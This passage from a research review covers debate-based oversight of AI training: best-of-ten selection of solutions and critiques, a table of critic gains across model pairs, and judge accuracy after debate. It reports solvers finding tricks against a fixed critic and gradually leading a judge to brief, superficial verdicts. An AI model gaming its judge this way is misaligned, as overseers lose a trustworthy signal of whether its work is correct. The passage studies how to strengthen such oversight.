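3. To simulate a better-trained solver, they draw ten solutions at random and keep the one that does best with the judge.
4. To simulate a better-trained critic, they do the same with the critiques, keeping the one that most reduces the solver's chance of winning.

Because the draws allow repeats, the highest-scoring solution is selected with probability 1 − (49/50)¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. The selection is therefore much stronger than a single training step but far from perfect play.

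On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, but adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect. Adding a rebuttal further raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks. The study could easily have missed a small effect, because it used only 28 questions and the results grow noisier as the selection gets stricter.

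The disagreement with Kenton and colleagues may come from how long the solver has to adapt. Picking the best of ten responses can't produce a trick that the model almost never uses, but over a full training run, a solver can discover a trick that works against a fixed critic and then use it on every problem. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that stronger critics may become useful only once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary critic.

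A critic also needs to know something that the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without any training. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model could agree or disagree with it. The baseline judge heard only the proposer's defence. The gains in the table are in macro-F1, a score for the judge's verdicts that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

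| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

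The critic helped in the first three pairs, where it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution reinforces it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals changed almost nothing.

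In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without testing them. Because both problems occurred in the same pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't show which one mattered more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Judges differ in other settings too. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

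Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will test the critic's claims. One check at the start would not be enough for a long training run. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the lone solver gradually led a careful judge to give brief, superficial verdicts, even though the judge's weights did not change.
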